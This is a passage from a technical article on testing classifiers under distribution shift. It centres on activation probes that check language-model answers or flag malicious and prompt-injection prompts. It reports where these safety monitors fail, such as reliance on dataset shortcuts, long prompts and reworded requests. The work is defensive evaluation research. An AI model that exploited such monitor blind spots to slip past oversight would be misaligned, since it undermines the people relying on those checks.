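Even a perfect correlation between overall accuracies on two datasets would not show which kinds of mistakes the classifiers make on the second. Suppose five classifiers make 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 mistakes on one dataset, all of them dogs labelled as cats. On a second dataset they make 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36 mistakes, all of them foxes labelled as dogs. The correlation is exactly 1, but nobody could have learned from the first dataset that the classifiers mistake foxes for dogs.

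Real classifiers show milder versions of this. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on clothing photographs, one augmentation method raised the average score across eight shifted test sets from 55.1 to 57.1, but lowered the score on the set with small items from 39.4 to 37.6. Salaudeen and colleagues found that, in the chest X-ray data, classifiers with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged outline of the heart and the area around it.

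## Classifiers that read a language model's internal states

Image classifiers often rank similarly on different shifted test sets, but rankings are less consistent for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 activations per token.

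To build a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the language model, records the activations at one layer and trains a classifier to predict the label from them. The language model stays unchanged. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Some probes predict whether the language model's answer to a question is correct, and others predict whether a user's prompt is malicious.

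Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every prompt with a second language model could double the cost of a service, while a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

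A probe's developers can't choose what users will write, so the probe has to work on text unlike its training text. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but Google's researchers trained most of their probes only on shorter prompts because including very long ones made training 22 times as expensive. Similarly, a probe that checks answers is most useful for questions whose answers nobody has looked up, and those questions can't be in its labelled training data.

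### Five ways to train an answer-checking probe

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well they predict correctness on unfamiliar data. Their collection of training and test sets, ProbeDrift, has three test sets with short answers: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). Three others require longer answers or summaries.

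Each probe in the main comparison learned from 1,800 examples. The researchers kept the test questions the same and changed where the training examples came from:

| Setting | Training data for the short-answer tests |
|---|---|
| Same distribution | Other questions from the test's own dataset |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both questions and summaries |
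| One dataset, same task | Medical questions |
| Different task | 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, different task | Summaries of dialogues |

They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures whether discarding the answers that a probe rates least reliable leaves better ones behind. The calculation starts with all the answers, discards them one by one and plots the average correctness of the rest. It then compares the area under this curve (A) with the areas for a random order and a perfect order:

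PRR = (A for the probe − A for random order) / (A for perfect order − A for random order)

Suppose a language model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. If the wrong ones are discarded first, which is the perfect order, average correctness with four, three, two and one answers left is 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.792. A random order gives 0.5 on average at every step. A probe that discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gives 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 0.667. Its PRR is its gain over the random order divided by the perfect order's gain, which is 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. A perfect probe would score 1, guessing would score 0 on average, and a negative score is worse than guessing.

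These are the average scores on the three short-answer test sets for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Setting | SAPLMA | HUQ-SATMD | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Different task | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes as input the middle layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. HUQ-SATMD measures how far the activations lie from those of training examples and combines this distance with the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. The baseline uses only that probability and needs no training data, so its score is the same in every row.

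HUQ-SATMD did as well with leave-one-out training as on its own distribution, but when it was trained only on medical questions, it ranked answers worse than a random order would. SAPLMA scored 0.13 lower than HUQ-SATMD in the first setting and 0.40 higher in the second. Someone who tested only with leave-one-out training would therefore have chosen HUQ-SATMD and might have called it robust. Chance differences between training runs probably can't explain the 0.40 gap, because when the researchers retrained SAPLMA with other random seeds, the standard deviation of its average over three datasets was 0.05 or less.

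Neither method was clearly better than the untrained baseline under any shift. Of the probes Stacey and colleagues tested on short answers, only HUQ-SATMD with leave-one-out training beat the baseline, by 0.02. But the baseline isn't a general solution, because it averaged −0.01 on the three test sets with longer outputs. The researchers also built a hybrid that relies more on the baseline as the activations get further from the training data. The hybrid scored at least 0.57 in every setting on short answers, but it was close to guessing under every shift on longer outputs.

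The settings are meant to run from the mildest shift to the most severe, but SAPLMA did worst after training on medical questions, even though they shared the test's task. As with the two cell-image test sets, the apparent size of a shift predicted its effect poorly.

Some design choices matter much more on other distributions than on the training distribution. Averaged over six language models, SAPLMA scored 0.59 with the middle layer and 0.55 with the last layer on same-distribution data. When it was trained on a different task, the scores were 0.20 and 0.05. A developer who tested only on a random held-out set would have had little reason to prefer the middle layer.

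### How earlier papers tested their probes

Stacey and colleagues also surveyed 16 earlier papers on probes of this kind. Three had no test on shifted data. They report that 54% of the other 13 tested only one type of shift, but their table shows six (46%) with one type and seven with two. None covered all three types they distinguish: leave-one-out training, training on a single dataset for the same task, and training only on different tasks. No two papers used the same combination of shifted datasets, so their claims are hard to compare.

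The new method beat every baseline on shifted data in four of the six papers that tested one type of shift and in three of the seven that tested two. We would expect this difference if further tests tend to expose weaknesses, but 13 papers are too few to show that they do.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) examined linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The 18 public datasets used contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The harmless prompts included office emails and general questions. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 for testing.

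The test was leave-one-dataset-out, which trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. With ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both the training and test data, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. With leave-one-dataset-out it was 0.912. On three other language models the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

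The loss varied greatly between datasets. Six of them have an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was unfamiliar:

| Dataset | Familiar dataset | Dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
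| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples, and Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, so the gaps are approximate. But a developer who left out only SafeGuard would have concluded that the method loses almost no accuracy on new data, even though accuracy fell by a quarter when Jayavibhav was left out.

The best layer and token for reading the activations also depended on the dataset. Fomin compared several layers and two tokens, one marking the end of the user's message and one just before the model's reply. The table gives accuracy on some of the left-out datasets. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 31 is the last.

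| Left-out dataset | Layer 31, end of message | Layer 31, before reply | Layer 27, end of message | Layer 27, before reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 65.0% |
| LLMail | 71.4% | 29.1% | 84.0% | 24.1% |
| Mosscap | 79.4% | 82.2% | 73.4% | 86.3% |
| BIPIA | 63.1% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 49.8% |
| All 17, weighted by size | 81.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Someone who tuned the probe on HarmBench would have picked the token before the reply, and the probe would have missed more than 70% of the malicious emails in LLMail. The choice of language model mattered too. Probes caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts in the InjecAgent dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, but none with the smallest model in the study.

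*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and five types of probe. Fomin worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check. Accuracy varied even more than in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across left-out datasets. The results hardly varied in ordinary cross-validation, where the AUROC was 0.998 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 across the five parts of the data.

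The best type of probe also varied by dataset. MultiMax, which bases its score on the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt, had the best overall accuracy, at 82.1% compared with 77.5% for a linear probe. On InjecAgent, however, the linear probe detected every malicious prompt and MultiMax detected 6.6%. On one dataset of harmless requests to use software tools, the linear probe classified 7.3% of the requests correctly, while an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, classified 99.5% correctly.

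The result for a left-out dataset may also depend on which datasets remain in the training data. Both studies each trained a linear probe without OpenOrca, which contains only harmless instructions, using the same layer and token of the same language model. Their probes correctly classified 98.0% of OpenOrca's prompts as harmless in the first study and 60.9% in the second. The studies also trained their probes differently, which may explain part of the gap.

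### When the dataset gives away the label

The probes probably scored so well in cross-validation because they could use a prompt's source as a shortcut. Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. In the other six, one class is often much more common. Based on the published counts, a classifier that always predicted the more common class in a prompt's source dataset, ignoring the prompt itself, would be right about 90% of the time.

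A classifier can easily tell which dataset a text came from by its activations, just as it can tell which hospital a chest X-ray came from. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset from the activations at layer 31, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Cross-validation does not stop a probe from using the dataset as a shortcut. Leaving out a dataset prevents the probe from learning to recognise it, but the probe may still apply shortcuts learned from the others. For example, if it has learned from Enron's office emails that emails are harmless, it will tend to miss the malicious emails in LLMail.

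To find features that depend on one dataset, Fomin first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each corresponds to one concept. Let w be a feature's weight in a linear probe trained on every dataset, and w(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. Then:

coefficient retention = the lowest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i

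Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without dataset A, 1.8 without dataset B and 0.06 without dataset C. Its retention is 0.06/2.0, or 3%, so nearly all of its weight depends on dataset C. One of the real features also had a retention of 3%, because nearly all of its weight depended on the Jayavibhav dataset.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed these as shortcuts. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The share classed as shortcuts would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Low retention also does not prove that a feature is irrelevant to the task. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, a feature that correctly detects that kind will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

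Removing the 14 features did not solve the problem either. The average AUROC on left-out datasets changed by only 0.001, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In a separate experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, and the overall result was 1.75 points worse. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify malicious prompts.

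Rewritten prompts provide more direct evidence of shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a language model to replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had classified 99.5% of the test prompts correctly, but it recognised only 21% of the rewritten prompts from the AdvBench dataset as harmless. It classified 96% correctly after another rewrite changed the phrasing but kept the harmless meaning. The probe had learned how malicious prompts in its training data were usually phrased.

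Datasets with a single class also make testing harder. A probe that labels everything harmless gets 100% on Enron, and an AUROC can't be calculated there because Enron has no malicious prompts. Fomin therefore pooled the predictions for all the left-out datasets to get the AUROC of 0.912. But each dataset's scores come from a different probe, and a score of 0.3 may be high for one probe and low for another. For one type of probe, David and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.844 within the seven datasets that had both classes, but only 0.747 when they pooled the scores.

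Single-class datasets do not account for all of the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy in Fomin's study. On five datasets with a reasonable mixture of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the test dataset was left out of training.

### Testing a method and testing a finished classifier

ProbeDrift and leave-one-dataset-out both train a new probe for each setting, so they test a training method rather than a single trained probe. For instance, HUQ-SATMD's scores of 0.59 and −0.14 come from different probes that ranked answers to the same questions. These tests are useful to a developer who is choosing a method and expects to train on all available data. But they don't test the probe that the developer finally releases, which is trained on all the datasets. Supporting a claim about that probe requires freezing it and running it on several new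 datasets, as Lu and colleagues did with their cell classifiers.

Parts of ProbeDrift come close to such a test, because several test sets share the same training data. The table gives SAPLMA's scores on the four question-answering sets. PubmedQA contains biomedical questions and has longer answers than the other three.

| Training data | TriviaQA | SciQ | CoQA | PubmedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test's own dataset | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
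| Medical questions | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

SAPLMA trained on medical questions did fairly well on TriviaQA but was almost useless on CoQA. Anyone who tested only on TriviaQA would have preferred medical questions to summaries as training data, and would have badly misjudged performance on CoQA. Scores on a single test set can vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the difference between 0.46 and 0.03 is probably too large to be.

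Wang and colleagues did test finished probes. They trained each one on harmless prompts from a dataset called Alpaca and malicious prompts from one other dataset, then ran it on three datasets it had not seen. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Malicious training data | New prompts from the training datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
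| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

If Dolly had been the only shifted test set, the second probe would have looked robust and better than the first, although it misses more than 90% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench. It labels most unfamiliar prompts harmless, which causes those misses and partly explains its high accuracy on Dolly. Either malicious dataset would have been enough to reject both probes. The researchers found similar failures with all seven language models they tried, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

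More varied training data seems to help, but unevenly. Fomin trained linear probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both datasets consist of harmful requests.

Google's tests are closer to actual use. Kramár and colleagues fixed each probe's threshold on validation data and then ran the probe on nine shifted test sets. The table gives error rates for four probes on four of these sets:

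| Probe | Short malicious prompts missed | Long malicious prompts missed | Malicious conversations missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |

The four probes perform similarly on short prompts, but the attention probe misses 88% of the long malicious prompts, probably because a short malicious passage has little influence on a weighted average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The rolling attention probe largely solves this problem by taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

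The MultiMax probe has the opposite fault. It catches every long malicious prompt but also flags 82% of the harmless ones, so it would look perfect if the only long test prompts were malicious. Results for some MultiMax probes varied a lot between training runs, so another run might have produced fewer false alarms. No classifier was best on all nine test sets. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly.

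Some probes hold up under shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model has mixed up which item in its prompt goes with which. The researchers fitted each probe once, froze it, and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material, one at a time. On all six language models in this test, the probe still detected mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did under each change, by 0.10 on average.

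*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that probes that predict whether code is correct stayed well above chance on a different benchmark, and occasionally did better there than on data like their training data. In both studies the task stayed the same, and performing well above chance is a lower standard than matching an untrained baseline. Still, the results are good evidence that a change of data does not always make a probe fail.

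### Whether these failures are covariate shift

The failures in ProbeDrift may involve more than a change in the inputs. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still predict correctness when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the activations still contained the information, but probes trained on other datasets could not use it. In one experiment, they fitted a simplified linear probe to nine other datasets and applied it to PubmedQA. Its predictions correlated with correctness at 0.62 on the training data and −0.07 on PubmedQA, compared with 0.35 for a probe fitted to PubmedQA's own training data. They conclude that the relation between activations and correctness appears to change between datasets. If x is the activations and y is correctness, this is a change in p(y|x), which is concept shift.

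However, a linear probe can fail in this way even if p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a straight line fitted to the curve y = x² slopes upwards between 0 and 1 but downwards between −1 and 0. If two datasets occupy different regions of activation space, a linear probe may likewise need different weights for each, even without concept shift. To distinguish this from concept shift, researchers would have to compare inputs that both datasets share.

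Whether a change of dataset is covariate shift also depends on what counts as the input. If the input x is the full text of a question and its answer, the answer's correctness doesn't depend on which dataset it came from, so a change of dataset is covariate shift as long as the scoring rule stays the same.

However, the choice of scoring rule can matter a great deal. ProbeDrift normally scores correctness with AlignScore, a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. With leave-one-out training, SAPLMA's PRR on PubmedQA was 0.04. Using GPT-5 to judge the answers instead changed only the labels, as the different definitions of sepsis did, and raised the PRR to 0.32.

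Disputed labels are less likely to explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether prompts were malicious, it classified 99.8% of AdvBench and 99.5% of HarmBench correctly, so the prompts' wording was enough to determine the label. Google's test of prompt length is probably the clearest case of covariate shift among these studies, because a malicious request is still malicious when it is surrounded by a lot of ordinary code.

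## What an adequate test on several shifts requires

A test of robustness should start with a written claim, because the choice of datasets depends on which settings the claim covers. "DeepLoc is robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim could be that this cell classifier recognises seven proteins in mouse cells on any day and with either of two microscopes, and misses no more than 20% of any class. This claim covers changes of day and of microscope, but not human cells or other microscopes. Setting the 20% limit in advance also prevents the developer from later picking whichever limit the results happen to satisfy.

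The next step is to choose test sets that vary these factors one at a time and together. If only one factor changes, the developer can tell what caused a drop in performance. But two changes may do more harm together than their separate effects suggest, and the developer can detect that only with a test set that includes both.

### A two-by-two test of the cell classifiers

Lu and colleagues tested their classifiers on the training plates, on new days with the original microscope (Test3), and on a new day with a second microscope (Test4). They had no images from the training days on the second microscope. A fuller design would include all four combinations:

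| | Original microscope | Second microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Training days | A | B |
| New days | C | D |

Combination A needs plates that the laboratory grows and images alongside the training plates but does not use for training. Test1 and Test2 come from the training plates, so comparing Test3 with either mixes the effect of a new day with the effect of a new plate.

Each combination should have several plates, say six, and every plate should hold all seven proteins. The six new plates should come from six different days, since six plates from one day would reflect only that day's conditions. Scanning every plate on both microscopes requires the fewest plates, because 12 are then enough to fill all four combinations. If the cells are alive, they will change between scans, so half of the plates should go to the second microscope first. One institution should grow all the cells, unlike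 in the original study.

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of endosomes in A, 6% in B, 12% in C and 30% in D. The comparisons are then:

| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| B − A | 4 points | New microscope, training days |
| C − A | 10 points | New day, original microscope |
| D − C | 18 points | New microscope, new days |
| D − B | 24 points | New day, second microscope |
| (D − C) − (B − A) | 14 points | Interaction of day and microscope |

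If the two effects were additive, the classifier would miss 2 + 4 + 10 = 16% of endosomes in D. It misses 30%, and the interaction accounts for the other 14 percentage points. A developer who had changed only one factor at a time would have expected about half the real error.

The original study cannot provide these comparisons because B is missing. DeepLoc missed 1.1% of endosomes on Test1, 24.4% on Test3 and 31.6% on Test4, which can stand in for A, C and D. If B were 8.3%, the effects of day and microscope would add up exactly. If B were 1.1%, the second microscope would increase errors only on new days. If B were 30%, the second microscope alone would be enough to cause nearly all the errors. The published results fit all three possibilities, and each would need a different remedy.

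For the Golgi, the miss rates were 0.5%, 15.2% and 1.0%. The effects could add up only if B were −13.7%, but a miss rate can't be negative. Either the second microscope makes Golgi cells easier to recognise on difficult days, or the days in Test3 were unusually bad for the Golgi and the day in Test4 was not. The second explanation seems more likely, but confirming it would require testing on several new days with both microscopes.

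Several plates also make it possible to calculate margins of error. Suppose the miss rate varies between similar plates with a standard deviation of 5 points. With six separate plates in each combination, the 95% margin is about ±6 points for a difference between two combinations and ±8.5 points for the interaction. Scanning the same plates on both microscopes usually gives narrower margins for the microscope's effect, because a plate's peculiarities affect both scans. A test with one plate per protein, such as Test4, provides no estimate of how much plates vary.

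Even the full design includes only one additional microscope, so it supports no claim about a third. The number of combinations also grows quickly as factors are added, and five factors with two levels each give 32. A laboratory that can't test them all could change each factor separately, then add the combinations it expects to meet most often and one in which all the factors change.

### Freezing the classifier

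The developer should finalize the model, the preprocessing and the threshold before the final test. Changing any of them after seeing the results creates a new classifier, and the results no longer apply to it.

The developer should also keep the way inputs are measured fixed, or test it as another factor. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* found that when measurements are less precise in the test data than in the development data, a model ranks cases less well and gives probabilities that are too extreme. When they are more precise in the test data, ranking tends to improve, but the probabilities are too close to the average rate.

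The datasets used to choose a model must be separate from those used for the final test. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 80% on shifted data, and each measured accuracy has independent sampling noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring one will appear to be about 84% accurate. Testing it on new images from the same source would correct that figure, but images from a different source are better because the chosen classifier may also suit some peculiarity of the first source. The tissue-slide test in WILDS uses different hospitals for model selection and the final test.

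### Reporting every result

The developer should report the result on every test set, including the error for each class, and give the worst result as well as the mean, because the mean alone can mislead. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that was tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The ratio of predicted to actual cases averaged 1.02, which is almost perfect. But the prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so the model might predict fewer than half of the cases that occur in one place and more than twice as many as occur in another.

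The worst result tends to get worse as the number of test sets grows, so it should be reported with that number, the spread of the results and a prediction interval. Suppose DeepLoc's sensitivity for endosomes is 94%, 91%, 88%, 86%, 85% and 84% on plates from six new days. The mean is 88%, the standard deviation is 3.8 points and the worst result is 84%. The same calculation as for the nine sepsis hospitals gives a prediction interval of 77% to 99% for another day, so a seventh plate might miss the developer's 80% requirement even though all six met it.

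Scoring a classifier separately on different kinds of input can show where its errors come from. Bayram and Ahmed divided the inputs in their artificial data into regions according to how much more common they were in the test data than in the training data, and scored each region separately. A classifier that fails only in the regions that were underrepresented in training probably needs more training examples from them.

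Simple baselines also belong in the report. A baseline shows whether a complicated classifier is worth using, and how hard each test set is. It also guards against judging robustness only by the drop in performance, which may be small for a model that was bad to begin with. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars, where the task is to predict how a car will move. The baseline saw only the car's own past movement. On unfamiliar road layouts, its error in the car's final position fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.7 metres, while the error of a neural network called AutoBot rose by 37%, from 2.5 to 3.5 metres. AutoBot's error was still less than half the baseline's. Across three kinds of shift, ranking the models by accuracy relative to the baseline almost reversed their ranking by how well they kept their performance.

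Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers on answer-checking probes and found that 61% lacked a strong trained baseline and 46% lacked a strong untrained one. These omissions matter because the language model's own probabilities were very hard to beat on short answers.

### Finding the cause of a drop

When performance falls, the developer should first check the labels, for example by mixing examples from the old and new datasets and having the same people label them all without knowing the source. If they disagree with the original labels much more often on the new dataset, the labelling rule has probably changed. The labellers' accuracy also shows how hard the examples are for a person. Lu and colleagues did not measure human accuracy, so it is unknown how far DeepLoc's 68% sensitivity for endosomes falls short of a biologist's.

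Training a second model on the new data can help show whether a classifier's accuracy fell because it transfers poorly or because the new cases are harder. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. If the model trained on the new data reaches only 81%, the new cases are probably harder for any classifier. If it reaches 94%, the new data contain useful information that the original classifier cannot use. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) makes this comparison in a simulation, where the researchers could calculate the best possible predictor for each new distribution. With real data, the new model is only a rough substitute for that predictor, especially if it has few examples to learn from. The comparison also requires separate plates for training and testing, which Test4 does not have.

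Other methods divide the drop into parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a two-part formula. Let Z₀(x) be the classifier's average error on input x under the old p(y|x), and Z₁(x) its average error under the new one. Then:

change in error = [mean of Z₀ over new inputs − mean of Z₀ over old inputs] + mean of (Z₁ − Z₀) over new inputs

The increase in error between two datasets can be split into the effect of covariate shift and the effect of a change in p(y|x). For example, suppose 80% of the old photographs are clear and 20% are dim, with error rates of 2% and 10%, so overall error is 3.6%. In the new dataset, half are clear and half are dim. The error rate is still 2% on clear photographs but 16% on dim ones, so overall error is 9%. With the old error rates, the new mixture would give an error of 6%. The change in mixture accounts for 2.4 of the 5.4 extra percentage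 points, and the other 3 come from the higher error rate on dim photographs.

The formula attributes those 3 points to a change in p(y|x), but the new dim photographs may be darker than the old ones. If the developer had recorded exact brightness instead of two categories, the same 3 points might have counted as covariate shift. The result therefore depends on which features the developer records. The paper's own method, SHIFT, searches for subgroups with a large drop and then for the variables that could explain it.

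The formula also requires the old error rate on every new input, which is unknown for inputs absent from the old data. Cai and colleagues point out that if most of a drop comes from such inputs, the old data may be of little use, and the developer may have to collect and label more data.

### Stating what the test left out

A test report should list the factors that never changed. For the cell classifier, these would include the type of cell, the model of microscope and the institution that grew the cells. A laboratory that studies human cells could then see that the results do not apply to it.

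The developer or user should also monitor the classifier once it is in use, because even the tested settings will change. Comparing new inputs with the tested ones requires no labels and can reveal a new scanner or an unfamiliar kind of patient, but not a change in p(y|x) that leaves the inputs looking the same. To detect such a change, someone has to label a fresh sample from time to time, as in the repeated local tests that some researchers want hospitals to run.

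### When there are few datasets

New datasets are often too expensive to collect, and some cannot be collected at all. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses loan applications. A lender cannot ethically force its customers to change their spending habits to test the model. Researchers have therefore developed ways to imitate shifts with existing data.

Subbaswamy and colleagues use worst-case reweighting. Like the earlier calculation for the dim shelter, it finds the subset of a given size with the highest average error, but the developer can hold the distribution of some variables fixed. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of clear cats, dim cats, clear dogs and dim dogs, with error rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 15%. The worst half of the data contains only dogs and has an error of 10%. If the developer holds the mixture of cats and dogs fixed, the worst half is the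 dim photographs of both, with an error of 9%. The 9% figure is a better guide to the error at a badly lit shelter that takes in both animals.

The method was tested on a sepsis model with records from 10,000 patients at one hospital. The test kept the distribution of demographics and disease fixed and allowed doctors' orders for a laboratory test to vary. Doctors had ordered the laboratory test for 11% of all the patients but for 23% in the worst 39% of the data, the same rate as at a second hospital in the network. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subset. This is encouraging, but it is one check, and the two hospitals had similar patients.

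The method assumes that the developer can estimate the error accurately for each kind of patient. Small subsets need a lot of data, because halving a subset's share roughly doubles the margin of error. The estimate may also be too optimistic if the model that produces it smooths out the high error of rare groups.

A worst-case subset can also be unrealistic. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe an artificial hospital that tests 27% of healthy patients and 73% of ill ones. In the worst subset of any size below 27%, every healthy patient has had the test and no ill patient has. No real hospital would test this way, so they describe the shift with a few parameters and limit the size of those parameters. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of testing (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the testing rate) raises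 the rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for ill ones.

To find the most harmful shift within the limit, they approximate the error with a curve. For a single parameter δ:

error after the shift ≈ current error + gδ + ½hδ²

Here g is how fast the error initially rises as δ increases, and h is how fast that rate changes. The existing data are enough to estimate both. The approximation is most accurate for small shifts.

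Thams and colleagues applied this to a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The shift had 31 parameters, which controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occurred together. The worst shift within their limit typically reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. In one case they examined closely, the worst shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. With a limit four times as large, the average drop was 23 percentage points. The estimated drop therefore depends heavily on the limit, which the data can't determine.

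The method also assumes that the dataset records the relevant attributes. A new camera could change how every face looks without changing how many people are bald, and the method would not account for the change in appearance. Thams and colleagues warn that if the developer leaves out important real changes, the worst-case result may be "overly optimistic and misleading".

Both examples of laboratory testing involve more than covariate shift. The model's inputs include whether a doctor ordered the test. If a hospital starts to test more healthy people, a test order becomes weaker evidence of disease, so p(y|x) changes. To create a pure covariate shift, the developer would vary only the distribution of inputs and keep p(y|x) fixed.

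Navarro and colleagues make controlled splits by choosing a property, holding out the examples at one extreme and training on the rest. They split about 45,000 traffic scenes in three ways, holding out about 15% each time: the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, the most dangerous scenes, and those with unusual road layouts. With a random split, the models' error in the car's final position was on average 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. With the controlled splits, it was 21%, 11% and 13% higher.

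This approach needs no new data, and every scene has the same format and quality, so the cause of a drop in performance is easier to identify. But it assumes that the split on the chosen property resembles a change that will occur in use. Like leave-one-dataset-out, it also trains a new model for each split, so it tests a training method. A developer who wants to test a finished classifier can only split data the classifier has never seen.

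All these techniques can reveal a weakness before the developer pays for new data. But they only rearrange existing examples, so they can't show how the classifier handles inputs missing from the data.

### How many test sets, and how large

The number of test sets depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier fails on fewer than 5% of shifts, a tester needs about 59 independent passes, as the earlier calculation showed. A useful forecast for the next dataset takes fewer. If results vary between datasets with an observed standard deviation of 5 points, the margins of the 95% prediction interval are:

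| Test sets | Margin for the next dataset |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±78 points |
| 3 | ±25 points |
| 5 | ±15 points |
| 10 | ±12 points |
| 20 | ±11 points |
| Unlimited | ±10 points |

Two test sets are almost useless for this purpose because they provide so little information about the spread in the classifier's performance. Beyond about ten sets, adding more hardly narrows the interval, although it may still reveal a rare failure. These figures assume that the sets are representative and independent.

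With a fixed budget for labels, many small sets usually tell the developer more about robustness than a few large ones. Suppose the developer can label 10,000 images, average accuracy is 90%, and true accuracy varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Test sets | Images in each | Margin for average accuracy | Margin for accuracy on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | ±7.0 points | ±0.8 points |
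| 10 | 1,000 | ±3.2 points | ±1.9 points |
| 50 | 200 | ±1.5 points | ±4.2 points |

Fifty sets give the best estimate of the average, but each is too small for precise estimates on individual classes. With seven equally common classes, a set of 200 images has about 29 of each, and the margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% is ±11 points. The worst of 50 small sets may also score low by chance. About ten sets, each with at least 100 examples of every important class, would be a sensible compromise for many projects.

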